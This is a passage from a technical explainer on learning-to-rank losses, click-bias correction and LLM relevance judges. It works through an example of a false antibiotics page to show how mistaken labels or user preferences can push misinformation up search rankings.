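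Each page belongs to several pairs. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) describes adding up a page's pushes from all its pairs before changing the model, which was originally done to save time. The first version of RankNet updated the network after every pair, so training time grew roughly with the square of the number of pages per query. With one combined push per page, training time grew roughly in proportion to the number of pages. The table shows the pushes for the antibiotics example, next to the errors that the pointwise method uses to change the model.

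| Page | Label minus score | Pair with A | Pair with B | Pair with C | Pair with D | Total RankNet push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (false "yes") | +2.0 | – | +0.73 | +0.38 | +0.12 | +1.23 |
| B (medical review) | 0 | −0.73 | – | +0.18 | +0.05 | −0.50 |
| C (general page) | +0.5 | −0.38 | −0.18 | – | +0.18 | −0.38 |
| D (off topic) | +1.0 | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.18 | – | −0.35 |

RankNet lowers the score of the medical review, B, more than that of any other page, including the off-topic one. B has the highest score but only the second-best label, after A. Squared error leaves B's score unchanged because it already matches B's grade. RankNet has no target score for B and compares it only with other pages, so it lowers B's score because a rater graded A higher.

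The same mechanism can also favour accurate pages. If the rater had noticed the false claim and given A a 0, the labels would put B above A. The model already ranks them in that order, so the loss would be only 0.313, and a push of 0.269 would raise B's score and lower A's.

### How RankNet performed

Burges and colleagues tested RankNet on 17,004 queries from a commercial search engine, with 569 features per page and up to 1,000 pages per query. They trained it on nearly 3.5 million pairs. On the top 15 results of unseen queries, the two-layer version reached an NDCG of 0.488 and the one-layer version reached 0.477. The basic form of PRank reached 0.412, and the best of the other methods reached 0.460.

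Pairwise training wasn't always better. Li and colleagues' pointwise classifier later beat LambdaRank, an improved version of RankNet, by about one to one and a half points of NDCG (out of 100) on the three sets of web data, though it also used trees where LambdaRank used a neural network. Burges wrote in his retrospective that fast training and large data sets matter more than the algorithm if the model is flexible enough. If he is right, changing the loss is unlikely to make up for labels that don't reflect whether a page is true.

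In the 2005 experiment, raters had sometimes given the lowest grade to pages that were quite relevant, so the training data lacked clear examples of bad pages. Burges and colleagues therefore added randomly chosen ungraded pages and treated them as having low relevance. Most of these probably were irrelevant, since the engine had retrieved up to a thousand pages for each query. But if an accurate page was among them, training would push it down relative to every graded page for that query.

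### When preferences conflict

The loss formula also works when the right order is uncertain. Engineers can show pages A and B to several judges and use the share who prefer A as the target probability. If 70% prefer A, the loss is lowest when A scores log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, points higher than B. If 50% prefer A, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal.

Preferences can also contradict each other. Burges imagines a confused judge who puts page 1 above page 2, page 2 above page 3, and page 3 above page 1. RankNet accepts all three pairs as training data but can't reproduce all three in its ranking. Köppel, Segner and colleagues proved in *Pairwise Learning to Rank by Neural Networks Revisited* (2019) that a network that compares pages by subtracting their scores always ranks them consistently. Training on the judge's three pairs pushes each page's score up once and down once.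 These pushes cancel when the three scores are equal, so the pages end up tied.

The model's probabilities must also be consistent. If A has a 60% chance of belonging above B, and B has a 60% chance of belonging above C, then A must have about a 69% chance of belonging above C. Burges and colleagues point out that no set of strengths in the Bradley-Terry model gives a probability of exactly 1, yet 1 is normally RankNet's target when it learns from grades. Its adjustments to the scores shrink as A's lead over B grows, but they never reach zero. Engineers can stop training when NDCG on a separate set of queries is at its best.

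The choice of loss, like the choice between NDCG and DCG, affects how many raters have to catch a false claim before the true page ranks higher. In the earlier case, raters who miss the claim give pages like A a 3, raters who catch it give them a 0, and pages like B always get a 2. A model trained with squared error will predict the average label, so it will rank pages like A above pages like B only if more than two-thirds of the raters miss the claim.

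Some regression rankers, including the one Li and colleagues used for comparison, predict the gain (2^label − 1) instead of the grade. This lowers the threshold to 43%, the same as for plain DCG. With RankNet, the threshold is 50% if A and B are the only pages, because the majority of comparisons decides the order.

McRank's scores can have either of the first two thresholds, two-thirds if it averages the grades themselves and 43% if it averages 2^grade. Li and colleagues tried both and found a negligible difference in NDCG, so an engineer could easily pick one without realising that the choice affects how often false pages outrank true ones.

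### How preferences reach pages without labels

Training a ranker on graded pages also changes its scores for similar ungraded pages, as with the two-feature ranker in the discussion of Google's raters. Li and colleagues note that features should be comparable across queries, because the model learns a single scoring function for all queries. Many of Yahoo's features describe the whole website as well as the individual page, so that the ranker can score pages on which the engine has little data.

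Training on pairs uses only the differences between the two pages. When A should rank above B, RankNet changes each weight in proportion to the difference between the pages on that feature. In the two-feature example, A is 0.20 lower than B on text match and 0.25 higher on directness, so the weight on text match falls and the weight on directness rises.

The weights start at 1 for text match and 0.5 for directness. The unrated page E overtakes B when the weights reach about 0.96 and 0.55, but A overtakes B only when they reach about 0.85 and 0.68.

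In a real search engine, many such pairs could teach the ranker to favour direct titles, close matches to the query's wording and confident answers, which would raise false pages that have these features. This is an inference from how the method works. Burges, Cao, Li and their colleagues measured relevance and had no labels for truth, so their experiments can't show how often this happens. On topics where the accurate pages are also the most direct, the same training would raise accurate pages instead. False pages would also gain less if the ranker had features that separate careful pages from careless ones and raters scored the careful ones higher.

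### Counting wrong pairs

RankNet's total cost is a smooth approximation of the number of pairs in the wrong order. The untrained order of the antibiotics pages, B, A, C, D, has one wrong pair out of six. A wrong pair counts the same wherever it occurs in the list, so swapping the pages at ranks 1 and 2 adds no more to the count than swapping those at ranks 14 and 15. In his retrospective, Burges wrote that RankNet gave a lot of weight to raising relevant pages from far down the list and too little to the few results that users see.

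His 2010 report uses an example of the problem to introduce LambdaRank, a method that gives more weight to the pairs that matter most for NDCG. The example is a list with just two relevant pages, at ranks 1 and 15. Thirteen irrelevant pages are above the second relevant page, which makes 13 wrong pairs. Suppose training moves the top page down to rank 4 and the lower one up to rank 10. Three irrelevant pages are now above the first and eight above the second, so the number of wrong pairs has fallen to 11. By that count the ranking has improved, but its NDCG has dropped from 0.766 to 0.441, and a user who looks at only the first three results now finds nothing relevant.

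## Learning from whole ranked lists

Listwise methods compute the loss from all of a query's pages together, so a mistake at the top of the results can add more to the loss than one further down. Ordinary training can't raise NDCG directly, which would be the simplest approach, so researchers have found several workarounds. Most of them make the ranker match the labels more closely near the top of the list, which improves the results only if those labels are right.

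### Why ordinary training can't raise NDCG

Training relies on the gradient, which measures how a small change in each score would change the loss. NDCG depends only on the order the scores produce, and a small change usually leaves that order the same. In the antibiotics example, the untrained model gives the medical review, B, a score of 2.0 and the false page, A, a score of 1.0, which makes NDCG 0.843. NDCG stays at 0.843 if A's score rises to 1.99, then jumps to 1 when A's score passes 2.0 and the two pages swap places. The gradient of NDCG is therefore zero everywhere except at ties, where it doesn't exist, so training can't use it to determine whether to raise or lower A's score.

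### LambdaRank and LambdaMART

Burges, Ragno and Le, in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*, avoided the problem by not writing down a loss at all. Training only needs the push on each page's score, so they specified the pushes directly. Their method, LambdaRank, sorts the pages by their current scores and takes RankNet's push for each pair. It then multiplies the push by the amount NDCG would change if those two pages swapped places and all the others stayed where they were:

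push = |change in NDCG| / (1 + exp(s_i − s_j))

Here page i has the higher label. Swapping A and B, at the top of the list, would change NDCG by 0.157, about 21 times as much as swapping C and D at the bottom, which would change it by 0.007. RankNet's push was already four times as large for A and B as for C and D, because the model had A and B in the wrong order. With the NDCG change factored in, LambdaRank's push is about 85 times as large.

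Burges and colleagues chose this rule by trying ten ways of setting the pushes and keeping the one that worked best on web search data. They also worked out the condition for a set of pushes to be the gradient of some loss, which is that changing page j's score must affect page i's push exactly as much as changing page i's score affects page j's. For any fixed order of the pages, LambdaRank has such a loss, which is RankNet's loss multiplied by the change in NDCG. But the order changes during training, and *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank* (Bruch, 2021) still described the overall loss as unknown.

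The evidence that LambdaRank maximises NDCG is therefore experimental. In a test Burges describes, researchers train a model, change its weights slightly in random directions and measure NDCG after each change. If 459 random changes all lower NDCG, they can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of directions would raise it. He reports that LambdaRank reaches a local peak in NDCG, though a very different set of weights could still give a higher NDCG.

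In the original tests, LambdaRank clearly beat RankNet on artificial data and did better on web search data with 10,000 training queries. On the web data, a one-layer network trained with LambdaRank roughly matched a two-layer network trained with RankNet, at least when NDCG covered more of the list. On a company's internal search data, which had only 400 queries, the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

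LambdaMART uses the same pushes to train decision trees. It computes the push on every page in the training data, then fits a small tree to predict the pushes from the pages' features. It adds a fraction of the tree's output to each page's score, sorts the pages again, and fits the next tree to the new pushes. A model may contain hundreds or thousands of trees. Each tree groups pages by thresholds on their features, so if one groups together the pages with the query's words in the title, A's upward push also raises every other page in that group.

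### ListNet and ListMLE

ListNet does have an explicit loss. It turns the labels into a set of probabilities, one per page, which represent each page's chance of belonging at the top. A page's probability is exp(label) divided by the sum of exp(label) over all the pages. ListNet does the same with the model's scores and measures the mismatch between the two sets by cross-entropy:

loss = − the sum, over all pages, of target probability × log(model probability)

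For pages A, B, C and D, the target probabilities are 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032, and the untrained model's are 0.224, 0.609, 0.136 and 0.030. The push on each page is its target minus the model's probability. A gets the largest push up, 0.420, and B gets a push down of 0.373. D, the off-topic page, barely moves because its probability is already about right. RankNet keeps widening the gap between two pages' scores indefinitely, but ListNet stops when the gaps between scores equal the gaps between labels.

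ListNet is only loosely connected to NDCG. Bruch notes that earlier work had linked them only for binary labels (relevant or irrelevant). He changed ListNet's targets to depend on 2^label, as NDCG's gains do, and proved that lowering the new loss raises a lower bound on a transformed version of average NDCG. The actual value can be well above that bound, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the model with the lowest loss has the highest NDCG.

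ListMLE computes the probability of the correct order one page at a time. The model's probability of choosing A first is 0.224. Its probability of then choosing B from the remaining three pages is 0.786, and its probability of choosing C over D after that is 0.818. The product, 0.144, is the probability of the order A, B, C, D, and the loss is its negative logarithm, 1.94. The formula gives the first choice no more weight than the last, and Bruch calls the loss disconnected from ranking metrics. ListMLE also requires a complete order, but five grades spread over 24 pages leave many ties.

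### Smooth versions of NDCG

Another approach replaces NDCG with a similar function that changes gradually as the scores change. A page's rank is 1 plus the number of pages with higher scores. ApproxNDCG replaces each yes-or-no comparison in that count with a value between 0 and 1 from an S-shaped curve. RankNet's curve gives A, which is second, a rank of 2.23. A curve ten times as steep gives 2.007. SoftRank gets a similar effect by treating each score as the centre of a bell curve, so each page has some chance of being at each rank.

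*PiRank* (Swezey, Grover and colleagues, 2020) smooths the sorting step itself, so that a page can be partly in first place and partly in second. A setting called the temperature controls the amount of smoothing, and the loss provably becomes exactly 1 − NDCG as the temperature falls to zero. This is the closest link to NDCG among these methods, but at low temperatures the gradients became so large that training stalled or diverged, because the function was turning back into the steps that smoothing was meant to remove.

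### What the pushes do to the false page

The table compares the pushes on the four pages. The sizes are only comparable within a column.

| Page | RankNet | LambdaRank | ListNet | ListMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (false "yes") | +1.23 | +0.164 | +0.420 | +0.776 |
| B (medical review) | −0.50 | −0.087 | −0.373 | −0.395 |
| C (general page) | −0.38 | −0.050 | −0.049 | −0.129 |
| D (off topic) | −0.35 | −0.028 | +0.002 | −0.252 |
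| B's share of the downward push | 41% | 53% | 88% | 51% |

All three listwise methods put a larger share of the downward push on the medical review than RankNet does. Judged by the labels, this is correct, because the worst error in the list is ranking B above A. Training that follows the metric more closely therefore reproduces a mistaken label more faithfully in the positions that readers look at most.

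LambdaRank reproduces a correct label just as faithfully as a wrong one. If the rater catches the false claim and gives A a 0, swapping A and B changes NDCG by 0.305 instead of 0.157, so LambdaRank gives the corrected label nearly twice the weight. The change is larger because NDCG divides by the best achievable score, which is lower when A is worth nothing. When some raters miss the claim and others catch it, and only A and B in the top two places are considered, LambdaRank puts A first if more than about 66% of raters miss the claim, while RankNet does so above 50%. ListNet's threshold, with all four pages, is about 56%. Training for NDCG can therefore protect readers slightly better than RankNet when raters disagree, though it does more damage when they all make the same mistake.

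### How much the choice of loss matters

Yahoo's 2010 competition, a large test of these methods, ranked teams by expected reciprocal rank (ERR). ERR models a reader who goes down the list and stops at each page with a probability of (2^label − 1)/16. The score is the average of 1 divided by the position where the reader stops. On the antibiotics pages, ERR is 0.500 with A first and 0.375 with B first, so putting the true page first lowers ERR even more than it lowers NDCG.

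In Chapelle and Chang's results, a text-matching feature alone scored 0.429, Ranking SVM 0.437 and plain regression with decision trees 0.462. The winning team, from Microsoft, scored 0.469 by combining twelve models, eight of them LambdaMART, and the fifth-place team scored 0.466. The difference between first and second place was not statistically significant. Yahoo's researchers had expected large improvements from advanced ranking methods and were surprised by how little these methods improved on regression.

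They suggest two explanations. One is that some published gains were luck, since many papers used collections with only 50 to 106 queries. For example, SoftRank's developers reported that it beat squared error by 15.8% in NDCG on TREC data, but the two methods gave similar results on the developers' own web search data. The other is that the loss matters most when the model is too simple to fit the data. A weighted sum of features can't get everything right, so the loss determines which mistakes it makes. A large collection of trees can fit most of the labels whichever loss is used, so the choice becomes "of secondary importance".

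Tax, Bockting and Hiemstra (2015), in *A Cross-Benchmark Comparison of 87 Learning to Rank Methods*, pooled published results on 20 datasets and counted how often each method beat the others tested on the same data. ListNet, one of the most widely tested, won about half of its comparisons. LRUF, a much less familiar method, won 98%, but on far fewer datasets. LambdaMART won every comparison on NDCG for the top ten results, but on only one dataset. It is hard to name a winner because some methods were tested on so many more datasets than others.

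More recent experiments train the same network with different losses. Two groups did this on WEB30K, a Microsoft dataset with more than 30,000 queries and 136 features per page. In *Context-Aware Learning to Rank with Self-Attention*, Pobrotyn, Bartczak and colleagues (2020) tested a plain network, which scores each page separately, and one in which each page's score also depends on the other pages in the list. The table shows NDCG for the top ten results. The two groups used different settings, so their scores are not comparable.

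| Loss | Pobrotyn and colleagues, plain network | Same, with context | Swezey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (root mean) | 0.503 | 0.534 | – |
| Ordinal | 0.510 | 0.549 | – |
| RankNet | 0.498 | 0.529 | 0.376 |
| LambdaRank | 0.509 | 0.541 | 0.426 |
| NDCGLoss 2++ (a refinement of LambdaRank) | 0.512 | 0.545 | – |
| ListNet or a close variant | 0.502 | 0.543 | 0.382 |
| ListMLE | 0.491 | 0.522 | – |
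| ApproxNDCG | – | – | 0.434 |
| PiRank | – | – | 0.446 |

Pobrotyn and colleagues found that the choice of loss changed the plain network's score by about 0.02, and that even the worst network with context beat the best one without it. Squared error, the simplest loss, did better than RankNet and ListMLE. The ordinal loss, which trains the network to predict whether a page reaches each grade and so works on one page at a time, did best overall. Swezey and colleagues found a much larger range across losses, 0.07. Tuning may account for part of the difference, since Pobrotyn's group tuned its models separately for each loss, while Swezey's group used the same network settings for every loss.

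For misinformation, the labels matter more than any of these differences. In the antibiotics example, the choice of loss changes which page ranks first only when between 43% and about 70% of raters miss the false page's claim. If fewer miss it, every loss ranks the medical review first, and if more miss it, every loss ranks the false page first.

Some losses cope better than others with careless labelling. Bruch replaced a share of the training labels with random grades and found that LambdaMART got worse faster than trees trained with his own loss. But a ranker that resists random errors will still learn a mistake that most raters share.

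### Rankers built on transformers

The same losses can train transformers, the type of neural network behind BERT and today's large language models. The usual training data is MS MARCO, the collection of Bing questions on which BERT beat earlier rankers in 2019. Most of its training questions have just one passage marked as relevant, even though other passages may answer them equally well.

If page A were the only marked passage for the antibiotics query, ListNet's target would be 1 for A and 0 for everything else. The downward push on the medical review's score would grow from 0.373 to 0.609, because the review would have the same target as an irrelevant page. With only one marked passage per question, what the ranker learns depends heavily on whether that passage is accurate.

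Many transformer rankers are pointwise. A common design trains a language model to output "true" or "false" depending on whether a passage is relevant, and uses the probability of "true" as the score. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025), a survey and comparison, describes another design, RankT5, which outputs a number directly and learns from ranking losses. Developers also combine pointwise and listwise training. The ranker in *MagicSelector* (2026), which picks software tools for AI agents, first learns to judge each tool separately and then trains on whole lists with a ListNet-style loss.

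### Asking a language model to grade, compare or sort

A large language model can also rank pages without any training for the task. *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (2025) describes the main ways to prompt one. To grade a page, a program either asks the model whether the page is relevant and uses the probability of "Yes", or measures how likely the model is to generate the query when given the page. To compare two pages, it asks the model which is more relevant. To sort a list, it numbers the pages and asks the model for the numbers in order of relevance.

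The words pointwise, pairwise and listwise now describe both these prompts and losses, which can be confusing. *Autoregressive Ranking* (2026) notes that "listwise" may mean only that the model writes out a ranked list. A model can do that without being trained on a listwise loss, and a ranker trained with a listwise loss such as ListNet can score pages one at a time.

Each kind of prompt has drawbacks. Grading 100 pages takes 100 calls to the model, but the grades may not be consistent from page to page. Comparing every pair takes 4,950 calls, although a sorting algorithm needs fewer. Asking the model to sort a whole list takes the fewest calls, but a long list may not fit into one prompt, so the program works through overlapping windows and carries the best pages from one window to the next. The result can also depend on the pages' initial order. According to *ResRank* (2026), comparing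 pairs is less sensitive to this order than sorting lists.

RankGPT, which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, showed that prompting a language model to sort pages could work very well. Developers then trained smaller models, such as RankVicuna and RankZephyr, to imitate GPT-4's rankings. These models learn to predict the number of the next page in the correct order, and this training closely resembles ListMLE. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) describes a system, FIRST, that adds a ranking loss to the word-prediction loss used in this training.

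### Whether reasoning helps

Since 2025, developers have trained rankers to write out their reasoning before giving an answer. *ReasonRank* (2025) prints the prompt for one of them, which instructs the model to think first and then order the passages by relevance to the query. The prompt doesn't mention accuracy. A language model may well have learned that antibiotics don't cure colds, but this prompt doesn't instruct it to rank a page lower for claiming that they do.

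Reasoning doesn't always improve relevance. *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) compared pointwise rankers trained on the same set of about 386,000 examples, with and without written reasoning. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, had an average NDCG on MS MARCO tests of 0.624 without reasoning and 0.574 with it. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions whose relevant pages are hard to find by matching words, it scored 0.310 without reasoning and 0.278 with it. Turning off reasoning in the model trained to use it raised its BRIGHT score to 0.308. Reasoning did help smaller models in a few subjects.

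This probably happened because reasoning made the scores more extreme. On one MS MARCO test, the plain ranker gave 11.4% of passages a score between 0.1 and 0.9, while the reasoning ranker gave almost none of them a score in that range. Once the reasoning ranker had judged a passage relevant in its reasoning, the score was nearly always close to 1. Such scores are good enough for separating relevant passages from irrelevant ones, but not for deciding which of two relevant passages should come first. Pages like A and B could both score almost 1, so tiny differences would decide their order.

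Rankers that reason over a whole list have done better. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran ten trained rankers on BRIGHT under the same conditions in *QReason*. The best, a version of ReasonRank with 32 billion parameters, raised NDCG from the 0.307 of the initial search results to 0.365. But six of the ten, including four that reason, made the results worse. The comparison put the rankers at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the initial search used queries that GPT-4 had expanded and the rankers saw only the original queries. Qwen3.5, a general language model with no special training for ranking, scored 0.355 without writing any reasoning.

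It is also unclear how much of ReasonRank's success comes from reasoning. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model, trained on ReasonRank's data but without written reasoning, got a higher average score on BRIGHT than the 32-billion-parameter version of ReasonRank. The training examples may have contributed more than the reasoning.

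Many of these systems use reinforcement learning, which offers another way around the flatness of NDCG. *Think Thrice Before Reranking* (2026) describes a typical method, in which the model first imitates about 10,000 examples of reasoning written by larger models, then practises on 11,000 more by trial and error. In this second stage, the model produces several answers, a program scores each one, and training makes the better answers more likely. The program only has to calculate the score, so the score can be NDCG itself, even though NDCG changes in jumps.

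Zhang and colleagues used this method to train a model that reasons about the query once and adds its notes to the query before Qwen3.5 sorts the pages. Part of the trained model's reward was the NDCG of the resulting top ten. The system scored 0.369 on BRIGHT, slightly above ReasonRank, and ran nearly eight times as fast on the subjects they timed. They acknowledge that the rewards measure relevance and don't explicitly cover faithfulness, and that ranking errors could expose users to less reliable information. With the labels in the antibiotics example, the NDCG part of the reward would be 1 if the notes led Qwen3.5 to put the false page first, and 0.843 if they led it to swap that page with the medical review.

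## Clicks and language models in place of human judges

Paid raters can grade only a tiny share of the query-page pairs that a large search engine handles. Rokon, Desai and colleagues estimate in *Scaling Dense Retrieval with LLM-Annotated Training Data* that one human label costs $0.10 to $0.50. They work on sponsored results in Walmart's product search, where a round of training uses more than 240 million labelled pairs. Human labels would cost $24 million to $120 million per round, and Walmart retrains every week.

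Search companies therefore also use two cheaper kinds of label: users' clicks and relevance grades from large language models. Clicks show which results people choose, and the models mostly imitate human raters' grades, so neither directly measures whether a page is true.

### Position bias

Clicks cost almost nothing and come from the people who typed the queries. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, count the second point as an advantage over expert labels, because a rater has to guess what a searcher wanted. But people look mostly at the top of the list, which leads to position bias, the tendency to click a result because it is high on the page, whatever its quality.

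Suppose 1,000 people search for "can antibiotics cure a cold". The false page, A, is ranked first, and the medical review, B, is ranked second. Everyone sees the result for A, half also see the result for B, and 30% of the people who see each result click on it. A gets 300 clicks and B gets 150. A ranker trained on these counts would treat A as twice as good, although people who saw B were just as likely to click on it as people who saw A were to click on A.

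The ranker then leaves A in first place, where it still gets twice as many clicks as B, and those clicks keep it there. Whichever page starts in first place has this advantage, whether its content is true or false. B can overtake A only if it is more than twice as likely as A to be clicked once seen. If the chance of being seen is 1 divided by the rank, a page at rank 10 must be more than ten times as likely to be clicked once seen to overtake the top page.

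In the January 2025 call documented in the U.S. Department of Justice exhibit, Pandu Nayak described an early Google signal that had this problem. It compared how often users clicked a link with how often Google had shown it. For the query "currency conversion", the first link might be reasonable but no better than the second, yet the signal would have reinforced the existing order. A Google engineer developed a version that accounted for each link's position.

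An older way of interpreting clicks treats each click as a preference for the clicked page over the skipped results above it. Joachims and colleagues accept that these comparisons are accurate. But the comparisons can only contradict the current order, so a ranker that learns from them tends to reverse the list. An engine could also shuffle its results at random to give every page a fair chance, but many users would see a worse list.

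### Dividing by the chance of being seen

Joachims and colleagues instead divide each click by the probability that the user saw the result, which they call the propensity. In the example, A's 300 clicks divided by 1 and B's 150 clicks divided by 0.5 both come to 300, the number of clicks each page would have had if all 1,000 people had seen it. At rank 10, where perhaps one user in ten looks, each click counts ten times. A page there gets about a tenth of the clicks it would get at the top, so on average the weighting restores the right total.

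The training method is a modified Ranking SVM. For each click, it adds up the hinge losses between the clicked page and all the other candidates, then divides the sum by the propensity. It needs no relevance labels for pages nobody clicked, which helps because you can't tell from a log whether a user rejected a page or never saw it.

To estimate the propensities, the engine swaps its top result with a lower one in a small share of searches. The same page then appears in both positions, so any change in its click rate comes from the position. If 30% of users click a page at rank 1 and 15% click it at rank 2, the propensity at rank 2 is half that at rank 1.

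Joachims and colleagues first tested the method on simulated clicks. They took Yahoo's data, counted grades of 3 and 4 as relevant, and generated clicks with strong position bias, about a third of them on irrelevant pages. With enough clicks, the corrected ranker performed nearly as well as one trained on all the editors' grades. The uncorrected ranker hardly improved as the data grew, because extra clicks repeated the same bias. With few clicks, the uncorrected ranker did better. The correction counts one click at rank 10 as much as ten clicks at the top, even if it was accidental, so results from small samples are erratic. Limiting the largest weights helped.

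They also trained a ranker on about 7,200 real clicks from a search engine for scientific articles. In a live test it significantly outperformed the engine's own ranker, whose weights people had set by hand.

### When users prefer the false answer

The correction recovers what users would have clicked if they had seen everything. *Relevance* here means the searcher's own opinion. *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) describes a model in which users who have seen a document click on it only if they judge it relevant, whether or not that judgment is right.

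Now suppose that the medical review ranks first and the false page second, and that the false page's blunt "yes" appeals to a larger share of the people who see it.

| | Medical review (rank 1) | False page (rank 2) |
|---|---|---|
| People who see it | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share of them who click | 30% | 40% |
| Clicks | 300 | 200 |
| Clicks after correction | 300 | 400 |

Position bias had kept the accurate review ahead of the false page in the raw counts, and correcting for it puts the false page ahead. The correction has worked as designed, since the false page's 40% is higher than the review's 30%.

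More data would make this worse. Joachims and colleagues proved that, with enough clicks, their method finds the best ranker even if users sometimes click irrelevant pages, as long as they click relevant ones more often. In the proof, the difference between two rankers' expected losses contains the factor:

(click rate on relevant pages − click rate on irrelevant pages)

Replacing "relevant" with "true" makes the factor in this example 0.3 − 0.4, or −0.1. A negative factor reverses every comparison between rankers. If users had the same click rates on every query, the method would settle on whichever ranker put the true pages lowest.

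Whether people prefer false answers depends on the question. Some of the best evidence comes from health searches in the early 2010s. *Content Bias in Online Health Search* (White and Hassan, 2014) studied questions about medical treatments on a popular search engine, using search logs, long lists of results and crowdsourced judgments of the pages, and checked the answers against authoritative medical sources. The results were skewed towards claims that ineffective treatments work, and they amplified biases already visible in people's searches. Searchers often put words like "cure" or "treat" in their queries, which can skew the results the same way. An earlier study, *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* (White, 2013), examined searchers' own biases, including a preference for positive information.

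A preference for positive answers raises false pages when a treatment doesn't work and accurate pages when it does. White and Hassan also found that the indexed pages were themselves biased and that some ranking signals supported the bias. A skewed index can produce skewed results with any ranker, so we can't tell from their study how much of the problem came from clicks. Search engines have also changed a great deal since then.

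Time spent on a page, another common signal, has a similar weakness. White and Horvitz found that people spent less time on pages that contradicted their beliefs about a treatment. Someone who expects antibiotics to work might leave the medical review quickly, and an engine could treat the short visit as a sign of a poor result.

Engineers can correct clicks for biases other than position. In *Captions and Biases in Diagnostic Search*, White and Horvitz studied alarming language in captions, the short texts under each search result. A model that took such language into account predicted clicks significantly better than one that ignored it. They suggested that rankers could give less weight to clicks that alarming captions had attracted. An engineer could try the same with captions that promise a cure, but some of those promises are true. Unlike correcting for position, correcting for a preference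 for false answers requires knowing which answers are false.

### Google's use of clicks

Nayak said that Google avoids simply "predicting clicks", because clicks are easy to manipulate and are a poor proxy for a better user experience. Someone selling a miracle cure can pay people, or write a program, to click on the page that advertises it. Ordinary searchers' clicks can also favour a false page, as the example shows.

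Google still uses clicks. A signal called Navboost is essentially a large table of how often users click each page for each query. It covers the most recent 13 months and separates users by location and type of device. Search logs also help to train RankEmbed. Nayak's statement is best read as denying that Google ranks pages by expected clicks alone. Users' preferences can still affect the ranking through Navboost, but it is one of many signals, and others, such as page quality, can have the opposite effect.

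### What happens in social feeds

Social media companies rely much more heavily on users' reactions. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) rebuilt the ranker behind the "For You" feed on X from code the company published in 2023. The ranker predicts how likely a user is to react to a post in each of several ways, then adds up the predictions, weighting a reply at 13.5, a repost at 1 and a like at 0.5. Li and Gao ran the rebuilt ranker in a simulation based on about 40 million posts about the 2024 US election. They classed posts as low or high credibility by the websites they linked to, so the labels describe sources, not individual claims.

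Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the replies, reposts and quotes that low-credibility posts received, against 46% for high-credibility posts. The ranker adds up weighted predictions for each type of engagement, so many expected likes and reposts can make up for few expected replies. Changing the weights rarely helped, and 74% of 2,083 alternatives shifted exposure further towards low-credibility posts. A formula that lowered a post's score unless the ranker expected enough replies and quotes worked better, reducing the low-credibility share of exposure by up to about 8%.

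The study's data show a smaller advantage for misinformation than its title suggests. On X itself, low-credibility posts in the sample received on average only a third as many impressions as high-credibility ones. Judging by the simulation, they would have received even fewer under the other formula. The study also has little bearing on search, where a page has to match a query before anyone can click on it. Its main relevance here is that the way engineers combine users' reactions can matter more than the weight they give each one.

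### How a language model makes labels

An LLM judge is a large language model that labels the relevance of search results in place of a person. It can label millions of query-document pairs once, in advance, and a smaller, faster ranker then learns from those labels. Some language models instead rank results directly while the user waits.

Christakopoulou, Velaga and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Search Relevance*, built such a judge for Apple's App Store. They prompt the model to imagine that it is an App Store evaluator and to return only a grade. The prompt includes a search term, some information about an app, descriptions of five grades, and examples that people have already graded. Developers can also fine-tune the model by training it further on human labels so that it reproduces them more closely.

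The team compared three versions using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missed uses of a grade. With prompting alone, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.287 and one with 30 billion scored 0.382. Fine-tuning the smaller model on Apple's human labels trained it to the company's own standard and raised its score to 0.800, a far larger gain than the tenfold increase in size produced.

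The fine-tuned judge then labelled millions of pairs from the App Store's logs. Apple's ranker already learned from human grades, which measure how well an app matches the search, and from clicks and downloads. The same pair can appear twice in the training data, once with each type of label, and engineers control how much each type counts by changing its share of the data. Adding the judge's labels raised NDCG by 0.001 to 0.002 measured against human grades, and by 0.004 to 0.006 measured against clicks and downloads.

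In a worldwide live test, the share of searches that led to a download rose by a statistically significant 0.24%. Rare searches gained the most, because they have too few clicks to learn from. This could matter for health information, where an unusual question may have neither clicks nor human grades. But a download doesn't show that an app works as described.

### LinkedIn's judge

LinkedIn's engineers put more work into defining what the judge should reward. *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes their system for job search and people search. Experts on the product team write a policy that defines a good result, and grade a few hundred examples from 0 to 4. OpenAI's o3 model then grades the same examples, scoring features such as job title and location separately, and a formula combines the scores.

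When the model's judgment differs from the experts', the team finds out whether the model was wrong, an expert was wrong, or the policy was unclear. The model was often right, because it had used evidence deep in a long job posting or profile that a person had overlooked.

Le and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their version counts small disagreements less than large ones. For people search, four rounds of revision raised the judge's agreement with the experts from 0.67 to 0.77, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.83. For job search, the judge agreed with the experts at 0.76, and the experts agreed with each other at 0.78.

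Because o3 was too expensive for daily use, the team trained a smaller judge on 312,000 of o3's labels. The smaller judge reached 0.72 for job search and 0.73 for people search. It cost 1/92 as much as o3 and less than 1/150 as much as the cheapest human labelling the team could price. The team then used it to train an even smaller model that helps select jobs on the live service.

In two live tests on job alerts, the share of poor matches in the top ten fell by 29% and 51%, and LinkedIn's daily active users rose by 0.12% and 0.13%. The smaller judge also revealed a fault by showing a 40% rise in the share of poor matches in a week. The closest measure based on users' actions, the ratio of dismissed jobs to applications, barely changed.

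### Whether language models can replace human judges

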